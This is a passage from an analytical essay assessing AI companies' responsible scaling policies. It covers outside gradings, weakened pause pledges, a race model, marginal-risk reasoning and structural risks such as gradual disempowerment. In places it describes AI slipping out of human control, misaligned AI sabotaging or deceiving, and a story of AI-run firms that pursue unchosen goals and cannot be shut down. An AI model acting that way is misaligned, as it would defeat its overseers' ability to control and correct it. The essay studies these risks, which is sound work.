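| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
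| Governing risks (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and most scored near zero on looking for unknown dangers. For loss of control over a model, the companies typically described open research questions instead of the safeguards the graders were looking for. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described in any detail an executive responsible for risk.

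These scores deserve some caution. Campos co-wrote the study, and its criteria follow a risk-management framework that he and others had published earlier that year. Low marks therefore show that the policies fall short of that framework, but not that the framework is right. The graders also assessed only documents, and a company could act more or less carefully than its policy requires. They finished before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026.

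The peer ceiling is harder to dismiss, because it counts only practices that at least one AI company had already written down. The ceiling is lowest for risk analysis, where the science is immature and the reply about unprecedented risks is strongest. It is highest for governance, where the median score was only 20%. A company needs no new science to appoint an auditor or write down who can stop a release, so the difficulty of predicting what AI will do can't excuse the gap between the median and the ceiling.

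A more recent grading, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers the rewritten policies. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, gave seven outside experts evidence on nine companies, gathered up to 3 June 2026. The experts used 37 indicators in six domains, weighting each indicator as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. The indicators for the safety frameworks domain came from SaferAI. The table gives the results for that domain, for preparation against extreme risks from future systems, and for all six domains together.

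| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The institute concluded that the frameworks "have weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, properly independent audits or clear authority to decide. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers described this as moving the goalposts. Campos had predicted this for policies without a stated limit.

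A quantitative threshold is not enough by itself, as xAI's framework showed. The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted that xAI, unusually, used quantitative thresholds. By the summer, the reviewers had found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, and they judged the thresholds effectively non-binding.

The institute is an advocate as well as a grader. Its chair, its president and David Krueger, one of the seven reviewers, all signed a public statement against Anthropic four months later. This is a reason for some caution about the low grades, though the panel also placed Anthropic first, and its ranking of the companies broadly matches the order SaferAI's criteria would suggest. Both sets of graders worked mostly from what companies chose to disclose.

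### Whether the policies make scaling look safe

Campos's second criticism was of the phrase "responsible scaling", and it would still apply to a policy with better procedures. He thought the phrase suggested that companies already knew how to scale responsibly, and that holding off for a long time was not an option. If a company couldn't rule out a 1% chance of extinction, he wrote, "catastrophic scaling" might be a better name.

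Campos also thought supporters could oversell the framework by pointing to the strong policies it made possible, while companies adopted weak ones and took credit for the framework. Supporters expected the policies to improve with practice, but he knew of no evidence that a framework of this kind had ever improved substantially within a few years.

The record since then partly supports him. SaferAI scored Anthropic lower in July 2025 than in October 2024, and in February 2026 the company gave up its unconditional promise to pause. Readers can now learn more about the danger than in 2023, but the company promises less about what it will do.

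Campos proposed renaming the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments". Each would open by warning that nobody could show it was sufficient to manage catastrophic risk, and that governments should not adopt it as public policy. It would also point readers to the regulation that the company considered sufficient.

Supporters could fairly answer that they had called for regulation from the start. They did not hide the problem, but most of their warnings appeared in essays for specialists, while the company's own document carried the reassuring name. Anthropic does now call its policy voluntary in the opening sentence.

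RSPs don't seem to have replaced regulation, as some feared they would. According to GovAI, companies' frameworks became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. But this supports Campos's separate worry that lawmakers would build on documents with no stated limit on risk. California can fine a developer that violates its own framework up to $1 million, but Stelling and colleagues pointed out that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

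### The objection from people who want a halt

People who want to stop the development of more powerful AI object that an RSP lets a company continue until its tests reveal a danger that it can't contain. An October 2025 public statement reversed the burden of proof, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. When the evidence is unclear, such an RSP would let development continue but the ban would not, and with a new kind of system the evidence may stay unclear for years. An RSP can reduce this difference by treating "possibly unsafe" as a reason to stop, as METR recommended, but the company still decides what counts as possibly unsafe.

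Hubinger replied in 2023 that a good RSP was itself a pause, with conditions for starting and ending it. That answer was reasonable while companies promised to stop, but it is much weaker now that Anthropic promises to delay only in narrow circumstances that depend on its rivals. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that in June 2026 the company urged AI developers, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began to build their own successors. The Future of Life Institute noted that such proposals would take effect only if several well-resourced companies in several countries stopped together on verifiable terms, and that no company had committed to going first.

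### The November 2026 statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concluded that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accused the company of racing to be the first to achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little human involvement, even though it had warned that this could escape human control. They wrote that Anthropic used "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that served its own interests.

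Constantin (2026) reported in *Not a safe AI company* that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised the statement. The Future of Life Institute supported the statement with its own release, which quotes a line about curbing Anthropic's political influence. That line does not appear in the text on the statement's website.

The website lists about 90 names, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the legal scholars Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the leaders of the campaign groups PauseAI and ControlAI signed. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, also signed.

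People with such different aims could agree that Anthropic's reputation was undeserved, but they could hardly have agreed on what should replace its policy. The statement contains no call for a halt. The Future of Life Institute went further in its release. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, said Anthropic should immediately stop its drive for recursive self-improvement and press for laws requiring its competitors to do the same. Its chair, Max Tegmark, accused the company of warning the public about extinction while boasting to prospective investors that self-improvement was its competitive advantage.

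Anthropic did weaken its pledges on pausing, as the signatories charge. They are wrong that it did so "quietly", since the company announced the change and Karnofsky defended it at length in public. The signatories also offered no evidence about what investors or employees believed, so their statement can't show that the policy misled either group.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered some of this twelve days later. He wrote that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He also asked for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The delay is some evidence against an unrestrained race, but it is far short of the stop Aguirre wanted.

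The policy also gave the critics some of their evidence. Because Anthropic had defined an automated research threshold, its share prospectus had to warn that the company might imminently meet it, and on 10 November Anthropic announced that it had. A company with no RSP could have reached the same point without telling anyone. Investors and the public therefore got a clearer warning, but the policy did not require Anthropic to stop when it gave that warning.

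## The case that one company cannot hold back alone

Anthropic could carry on after its November finding because it had decided in February that stopping alone might make the world more dangerous. If a careful developer pauses and its rivals don't, they will still build the dangerous models, and it will have less say in how they do so. This is a collective action problem, in which each developer does better by not holding back, though all would be better off if all of them held back.

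### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled the argument mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its progress is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the most progress wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.2 causes a disaster 80% of the time, no matter how careful the other teams were.

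Suppose company A has a capability of 0.8 and company B has 0.6, and each knows both figures. If both choose perfect safety, A wins and there is no disaster. But B can then overtake A by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, A has to cut its own safety to get back in front, and so on. If B thinks losing to A is as bad as a disaster, it will keep cutting until its safety reaches zero. A can then stay ahead only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, the size of its lead, and the chance of disaster is 80%. How careful A can be therefore depends on how much safety B is willing to give up, even though B never builds anything.

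B will stop sooner if it would rather see A win safely than see a disaster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman call the strength of the rivalry "enmity". It is 1 if a company sees no value in a rival's safe win, and 0 if it values that win as much as its own. When the companies know each other's capabilities:

Winner's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With an enmity of 0.5, for example, B values a safe win for A half as much as a safe win of its own. A can then keep its safety at 0.4, because B would have to go down to 0.2 to beat it, and a 20% chance of its own safe win is worth no more to B than a 40% chance of a safe win for A. The table gives the chance of disaster for other combinations.

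| A's lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A company with a large lead can be careful and still win, and if the companies don't much mind which of them wins, even a modest lead allows considerable caution.

Extra rivals make a large lead less likely. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the best of two companies leads the runner-up by a third on average, the best of five by a sixth, and the best of ten by an eleventh. With an enmity of 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% with two companies to 83% with five and 91% with ten. The danger is smaller if companies differ more in capability, because cutting safety then has less effect on who wins.

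Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. If the two companies choose their safety levels without knowing anyone's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster in the same example is 50% instead of 67%. When a company can see a rival close behind, it knows how much safety it must give up to stay ahead, and the rival knows how much it must give up to overtake it.

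### What happens if the leader stops

The model explains why companies cut corners. It gives weaker support to the claim that a careful company makes things worse by stopping.

Suppose A insists on perfect safety whatever B does. B can now win with a safety level just under 0.8, and since B doesn't want a disaster either, it has no reason to go lower. A loses the race, but the chance of disaster falls from 80% to about 20%.

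Suppose a third company, C, has a capability of 0.5. If A insists on perfect safety, B still has to outrun C and can keep a safety level of only 0.1, so the chance of disaster rises from 80% to 90%. If C's capability were 0.1 instead, B could keep a safety level of 0.5, and A's restraint would lower the chance of disaster to 50%. In this model, then, a leader that stops raises the risk if the companies behind it are in a close race with each other, and lowers it otherwise.

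In the model, all the teams fear disaster equally. Anthropic's version of the argument adds that its rivals are less careful than it is, even when they aren't under pressure. Outside graders have given this claim some support by ranking Anthropic's safety framework first, but they mostly graded documents. The model also leaves out the harm that a company in second place can do and the possibility that safety helps a company compete, which Amodei's hopes for a "race to the top" depend on.

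### How Anthropic rewrote its promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives the collective action problem as the main reason for the rewrite. The company wrote that its earlier policy had promised to reduce its own models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same. It now thought that society should care about the combined risk from all developers. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the paused company could no longer do useful safety work. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

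| | Before version 3.0 | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Safeguards aren't ready** | Do not train or deploy the model. | Publish the risk and the reasons for going ahead; promise to delay only in two situations. |
| **Rivals have weaker safeguards** | Keep to the high standard, with a right to lower it. | Keep to a lower standard, and raise it if rivals do or if Anthropic has a clear lead. |
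| **Security against state-backed thieves** | Anthropic's own commitment at later thresholds. | A recommendation to the whole industry. |
| **A model can do an entry-level researcher's job** | Make an affirmative case that the risks are acceptable. | No such case at this level; the industry should make a strong argument at the higher automated research threshold. |

The main text of the old policy put no conditions on the promise to pause, but a footnote did. GovAI traced how this exception widened. In 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" that AI could help to stop, such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It said it would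 then also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

Anthropic already had the right to follow a less careful rival before 2026, but that year's revision made a lower standard the default, so Anthropic now needs a reason to go higher rather than a reason to go lower. The change matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, because that uncertainty now leaves the lower standard in place. By its own account, Anthropic made the change before any rival had given it grounds to use the escape clause.

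Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including ASL-3. But GovAI noted that it is now unclear whether the company would pause even if it failed to meet the commitments it still makes regardless of what its rivals do.

### The promises that depend on rivals

Appendix A of the policy is meant to preserve the old promise where keeping it would not put Anthropic behind a less careful competitor. Its two promises to delay models past the automated research threshold apply if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if every competitor at that level has shown that it can contain catastrophic risk. Anthropic also makes a weaker promise to put significant effort into matching any competitor's safeguard that is significantly better than its own and would cost it no more to copy, but it won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

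Neither promise to delay applies in a close race where one serious competitor is careless. The first lapses because the competitor is close, and the second because the competitor can't show that its safeguards work. This is also the kind of race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model predicts will go worst.

Anthropic may well be in such a race. Its November finding drew on what it expects from future models, as Zinner reported, so it may already meet the part of the first condition that requires it to be about to develop such a model. But the condition also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Two months earlier, Amodei (2026) had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI was speeding up progress, and that this was starting to happen across the industry. Anthropic would find it hard to hold that view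 and also have clear evidence of a lasting lead.

The conditional promises would work better if companies could see more of each other's safeguards. The danger from information in the model comes from knowledge of capabilities, so it does not settle whether companies should share more about safeguards. Rivals have a reason to hold back when a developer proves it is being careful, but a reason to hurry when it proves it is close behind them. Publications such as Risk Reports tend to reveal something about both safeguards and capabilities.

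In April 2026, Anthropic added a statement that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too. It described the revision as mostly a clarification, and the added sentence commits it only to considering a pause.

### The defence and the charge of broken trust

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a more practical account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves by then. He saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be much the same.

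He thought this requirement was doing harm before it took effect. The work towards ASL-3 had been urgent and focused, but for the next level the staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline was far off. He also felt the policy was distorting the company's risk assessments. As GovAI explained, a company has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so triggers a pause or very costly safeguards.

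Karnofsky accepted that slowing down might be right if Anthropic could be sure the rest of the industry would do the same, but he didn't think that was plausible. He also wrote that he did not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, although the policy he had led gives a collective action problem as its reason. He wanted the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain", and thought rigid promises often failed to achieve this because nobody could foresee which ones would be useful.

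GovAI analysts Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund disliked the change at first but later changed their minds. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could honour the promise and fall behind. It could leave the promise in place but use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer more transparency in return. They preferred the third, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

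They also thought Anthropic could have made more commitments that did not depend on rivals. It could have set minimum staffing or funding for its Roadmap goals, or required the board to approve any release above a certain level of capability. If the problem really is one of collective action, they wrote, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation that binds everyone.

Critics say that Anthropic broke its word. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz covered an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the abandoned promise to slow or stop among the reasons to ask what kind of company Anthropic was. Amodei replied with a list of choices that had hurt the company, such as delaying its Mythos model. Mowshowitz agreed that those choices had hurt it significantly, but thought that Anthropic had been forced into several of them. By December, he was saying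 that Anthropic's newer promise, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, had also fallen short in practice.

The better complaint against Anthropic is that it let people believe its commitments were binding. Accusing it of breaking a binding promise goes too far, because it had reserved the right to revise them. GovAI thought many people had understood the commitments as binding and that Anthropic had failed to correct them. Karnofsky conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to them. People may have joined or defended the company because of that impression, and they have less reason to rely on the conditional promises that replaced the original commitments.

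It is also unclear whether rivals' behaviour is what stops Anthropic from pausing. In his November essay, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and gave three reasons: authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. Only the first is a collective action argument. If the other two are enough by themselves, Anthropic would not want to pause even if every rival agreed to. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asked him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone who mattered.

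Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise does not depend on what rivals do, so it is hard to reconcile with the view that stopping alone only lets someone worse take the lead. Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei expected to notice in time if he was wrong.

### When every company counts only its own share

The policy lets Anthropic defend a decision to go ahead partly by citing its marginal risk, even if it has found that the industry's absolute risk is high. If it does, it must compare itself with competitors, report its efforts to get regulation, and explain how the comparison affected its judgement and what the benefits of continuing are. It must also say so if its own models pose a significant absolute risk. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if marginal risk plays a major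 role in the decision, but the policy does not specify who decides whether the role is major.

These rules make the argument visible, but they don't fix its main flaw, which appears when several companies use it at once. Suppose five companies sell models that are equally useful to someone making a biological weapon, and together the models create a 1% yearly chance of an attack. If one company withdraws its model, the attacker uses another, and the chance stays at 1%. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, even though withdrawing all five models would eliminate the 1% chance.

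A company that releases a more dangerous model than any now in use does add risk, but it can still call the addition small beside what is already there. Suppose existing models pose a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe, and every company accepts a release that adds no more than a tenth to the current total. If each release adds the full tenth, the risk grows like compound interest:

| Releases | Total yearly risk | Added by the latest release |
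|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | |
| 10 | 0.26% | 0.02 points |
| 25 | 1.08% | 0.10 points |
| 50 | 11.7% | 1.07 points |

Five companies that each released two models a year would reach the last row in five years. The fiftieth release alone adds about ten times the total risk at the start. Every release still passes the same test, so the total can keep rising until catastrophe is certain. A fixed limit of 0.2% on the total would have blocked the eighth release.

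Anthropic's policy defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes account of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", though Anthropic has not adopted a rule of one-tenth or any other figure. Anthropic and OpenAI each treat the risk from the other's models as fixed, although the other company could change it. Anthropic's board and trustees can refuse only Anthropic's share of the risk, and they would face the same argument that refusing it would achieve nothing.

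Anthropic's answer, recommended in its policy, is regulation in which third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough. Countries would coordinate their standards to avoid a race to the bottom. This would address the problem in the table if the third parties set a limit on total risk. Until someone sets that limit, a company that relies on marginal risk has no point at which it must stop.

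### When stopping alone still helps

A company can pause and still finish first if the pause is shorter than its lead. A company that is four months ahead can wait three, but it can't do so again until it has rebuilt its lead. Anthropic has held back a little without waiting for others, by postponing pretraining for its next model from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) noted that smaller research runs continued and would recover some of the lost time.

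Pauses of this length may be too short for the alignment research that is needed. In September, Amodei argued that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He thought that with current models, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But according to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, he has described Anthropic's lead earlier in 2026 as several months. A delay of a year or two would outlast that lead. Amodei proposed to gain the time through agreements between companies and governments, and Anthropic took only one of his three steps alone, which was to admit outside evaluators.

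A pause might also persuade governments to act. GovAI thought that because a pause would be so expensive, it would be a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that it could prompt the collective action Anthropic says is missing. A Risk Report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable but still justified a release would not have the same effect.

Karnofsky objected that a company may be unable to show that a risk is low long before it can convince others that the risk is high. Anthropic turned on ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its model posed little biological danger. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the danger was high. He thought a pause in that situation would look like a false alarm, though he could imagine situations in which pausing alone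 to warn others would be Anthropic's best option. His example is a good reason not to pause over every ambiguous result. But if a company waits to pause until the evidence convinces everyone, its warning will come when governments need it least.

Stopping alone does the most direct good when the danger is that the company will lose control of its own model, because that damage would add to any that rivals' models do. It does less to prevent misuse, since an attacker who can't get a weapon recipe from one model can try another. Suppose each of five companies has an independent 1% chance each year of catastrophically losing control of a model. The chance that at least one does so is 4.9%. If one company stops, that chance falls by almost a full percentage point, to 3.9%. For the pause to do no good overall, the risk from each of the other four would have to rise from 1% to about 1.25%, perhaps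 because they had lost a rival whose safety research they used. Anthropic argued in version 3.0 of its policy that a pause could have this kind of effect, but didn't estimate its size.

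## The case that safe models do not make a safe economy

Even if every AI developer slowed down until its models were safe, the businesses that buy those models would still compete with each other, and so would governments. Some researchers think this competition could lead people to lose control of the economy and the state even if no model misbehaves. If they are right, a responsible scaling policy (RSP) could achieve everything its supporters hope for and still not address one way AI could cause a catastrophe.

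### Harm without a culprit

Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the idea of structural risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Most people at the time sorted AI's dangers into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused a system or the system that failed. They wanted to know what had put people in a position where harm was likely.

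The main historical example for this case is the railways of 1914. European armies relied on timetables so tightly linked that a country had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent account, this helped turn a crisis into a world war, although the trains worked as intended and many governments thought they were defending themselves. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

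Structural pressure can also cause what looks like a technical failure. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Its sensors had detected her early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

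Zwetsloot and Dafoe test whether a risk is structural by asking whether it would fall much if one person or company behaved differently. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* accepts that a separate category of structural risks would have vague boundaries. Rohin Shah, commenting on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, took "structural" to suggest that nobody in particular was in the wrong, yet Uber's engineers were both under pressure and at fault. The difficult cases for an RSP are those in which a single developer's good behaviour changes very little.

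### The production web

Critch, a mathematician who has studied how to ease races between AI developers, described an extreme case in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, humanity dies out because of AI, though no single person, company or system is the cause.

The story begins with software that studies a company's finances and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also direct their staff. Companies that use it pull ahead, so the others have to use it too. The most automated companies negotiate faster than people can, and they increasingly deal with each other. Together they cover materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing, and this "production web" eventually needs nothing from companies outside it. One company in the web develops software that can do engineering work,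 including improving the management software. Within a few years, most of the companies have replaced all their staff, who leave with generous retirement packages.

Few people complain, because goods are cheap and plentiful. Regulators lose track of the companies, which have switched to digital currencies and no longer leave a paper trail in ordinary money. Courts struggle to find harm, because competition law measures it by whether consumers are worse off. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are not serving human interests, people depend on them for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

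Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate fast enough to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But some countries relax their rules to attract business, and the stricter countries must follow or lose importance. The ending stays the same because competition keeps rewarding whoever produces faster. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning the outcome hardly depends on who takes which step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so it may be easier to redirect the whole group than one member.

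The story is weaker as an argument about safe models, because opaque neural networks run Critch's companies and nobody can read their true objectives. Christiano asked why a company would pursue production at its shareholders' expense if its AI were aligned with those shareholders. He and others thought the story depended on alignment having failed, a danger RSPs do try to address. Critch answered that each part of the web could serve the people it dealt with well enough for them to keep it running, while the web as a whole worked against them.

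### A firm with a perfectly obedient AI

A firm's directors can lose their freedom to choose even if the firm's AI does exactly what they ask. As an invented example, suppose two firms make wooden pallets and each sells a batch for $100. Each spends $70 on timber and machinery, $10 on managers and buyers, and $15 on other staff, which leaves a profit of $5.

AI can replace the managers and buyers for $2 a batch. If a director still approves every deal, the delay costs another $4 in missed bargains. AI-run machines can replace the other staff for $5. The rival makes each change first and then sets its price $3 above its new cost.

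| The rival's move | Rival's cost | New price | First firm's profit if it refuses | First firm's profit if it copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces managers and buyers, with a director approving each deal | $91 | $94 | −$1 | $3 |
| Stops approving deals | $87 | $90 | −$1 | $3 |
| Replaces the other staff | $77 | $80 | −$7 | $3 |

At each stage, the first firm's AI gives the directors honest advice and carries out their decision. The directors still have the right to overrule the AI, but if they use it to keep the staff, the firm loses money until it closes. By the end, customers save $20 a batch, the staff have lost $25 in wages, and even the owners earn less than they did at the start.

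In earlier waves of automation, displaced workers usually found other work that machines could not do. The argument therefore holds only if AI can also do most of the new jobs, and do them more cheaply than people.

Safer models could make the process faster. Critch thought companies would adopt AI once it was reliable enough to serve their interests, well before it was reliable enough to preserve human control of the economy. The pallet makers' directors would also stop checking deals sooner if their AI had never disobeyed them.

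### From the firm to the state

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extended the argument to governments and culture. The title refers to people losing influence step by step as AI replaces human participation, without the sudden takeover that many AI safety researchers fear.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that institutions serve people for two reasons. People have explicit means of control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to function, which gives people influence that no law has to grant. A company needs staff to turn up, and a government needs workers to tax, officials to carry out its orders and soldiers willing to fight. AI could remove this second source of influence even if people kept all their voting rights.

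Rich countries raise roughly half their tax revenue from personal income taxes and social security contributions, most of which come from people's pay. If AI did most of the work, governments would depend more for revenue on the companies and investors that owned it, and would have less reason to educate citizens or keep them healthy. Workers could no longer win concessions by striking, and a ruler with automated police would not have to worry about officers refusing to fire on a crowd.

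Kulveit and colleagues expect these losses to reinforce each other. Companies that gain economic power can use it to oppose new taxes and rules. If AI also produces much of what people read and watch, it can affect what voters want. The paper treats a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe, even if humanity survives.

Some of the nearest historical evidence comes from states funded by oil instead of taxes. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross found that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. But in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Established institutions may therefore survive when a government depends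 less on taxing its citizens. But Norway still needs its people to staff its offices and armed forces, so its experience doesn't show what would happen if AI did those jobs too.

Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) models an economy in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows, wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to do the same work, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero. If AI becomes that capable, this result supports the economic step of the argument. People would not necessarily then lose political control, since they could still vote and own shares.

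Researchers have so far measured disempowerment more in individuals than in institutions. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. They found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, though it became more common over time. Two of the researchers also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study is only weak evidence for or against the larger argument, because a person can think clearly and still lose all bargaining power at work.

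### What Anthropic's thresholds could interrupt

Zwetsloot, Dafoe and Critch wrote before any company had an RSP, and Kulveit and colleagues make a general argument about AI and society. *What we're missing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also argues in general terms that structural risks would remain even if developers designed AI safely and people used it responsibly. In 2023, however, Christiano applied a version of the point to RSPs by name, saying they could not address the other ways humanity might ruin its future during rapid technological change.

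Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four capability thresholds, which the table compares with the steps that Critch and Kulveit describe.

| Threshold | Would an automating economy cross it? | What could the safeguards interrupt? |
|---|---|---|
| **Known chemical or biological weapons** | No. It depends on help with weapons. | None of the economic steps. Filters for dangerous biology would let through a request to run a purchasing department. |
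| **Novel chemical or biological weapons** | No, for the same reason. | None of the economic steps. |
| **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings** | Possibly, once companies or governments rely heavily on AI and give it wide access. | Sabotage by the AI, but not an open decision to depend on it. |
| **Automated research** | Possibly, if the automation includes AI research. | Theft, abuse by insiders and dangerous goals, but not lawful sales to competing firms. |

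The safeguards against misaligned AI are the most relevant to Critch's story, because they include monitoring and evidence about whether models deceive or sabotage. They could reveal that a company's AI was pursuing something its owners had not chosen. Anthropic also recommends that developers restrict the AI they use internally and review its code, which would keep people involved at the developer. Anthropic expects the threshold may eventually apply to AI inside governments. But the threshold concerns sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, and a ministry could lose its ability to work without AI even if the AI never sabotaged anything.

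The automated research threshold is better at detecting structural change. Models that could replace Anthropic's research staff would meet it, even if they cost about five times as much. Replacing the staff would be the first step of the production web, inside an AI company. Anthropic says it is concerned that rapid research in energy, robotics, weapons or AI could disrupt the global balance of power. For now it tests only AI research, partly because it finds this easier to assess. A model that could run most of the world's companies would not cross the threshold for that reason alone.

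Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that the threshold's other test, a doubling of the rate of AI progress, is not met if AI tools only keep progress steady while other sources of progress slow down. That exclusion makes sense for a threshold meant to catch the start of recursive self-improvement, but steady progress could still be enough to automate an economy, given time. Anthropic's November finding was about the pace of AI research, so it is poor evidence of how far other industries have handed decisions to AI.

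The comprehensive logs that Anthropic plans for this threshold cover its own AI development, so they would not show whether its customers had stopped approving their AI's decisions. The industry-wide recommendations could do more to stop a company's leaders from seizing power with its models, because they include controls that even a chief executive could not bypass. But those controls would not limit the power the leaders gained by selling the same models to willing customers.

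Anthropic's conditional promises to delay could slow every step, because other companies can't adopt an unreleased model. But the recommended argument for ending a delay concerns attackers, insiders and the model's own behaviour, so Anthropic could make that argument without showing that wages, taxes or elections would withstand the release.

The policy lets Anthropic consider these questions. Anthropic must explain in its Risk Reports how it decides which catastrophic risks to assess, and the dangers in the policy's table are only a minimum. It could add gradual disempowerment without rewriting the policy, and could report how quickly its customers were removing people from important decisions. Governments could use that information, but publishing it would not relieve the pressure on those customers.

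### Whether aligned AI would warn its owners

Carl Shulman, a co-author of *Racing to the Precipice*, thought that aligning each AI system reasonably well with its user would remove most of the risk in Critch's story. Honest AI advisers would warn presidents and chief executives of a coming extinction that would kill them too. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China accounted for roughly two-fifths of the world economy and a larger share of the AI and computing industries. Their governments have authority over the companies in their territory, and they have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much less serious reasons. They have also so far avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. Shulman thought there were few enough of them to strike a bargain.

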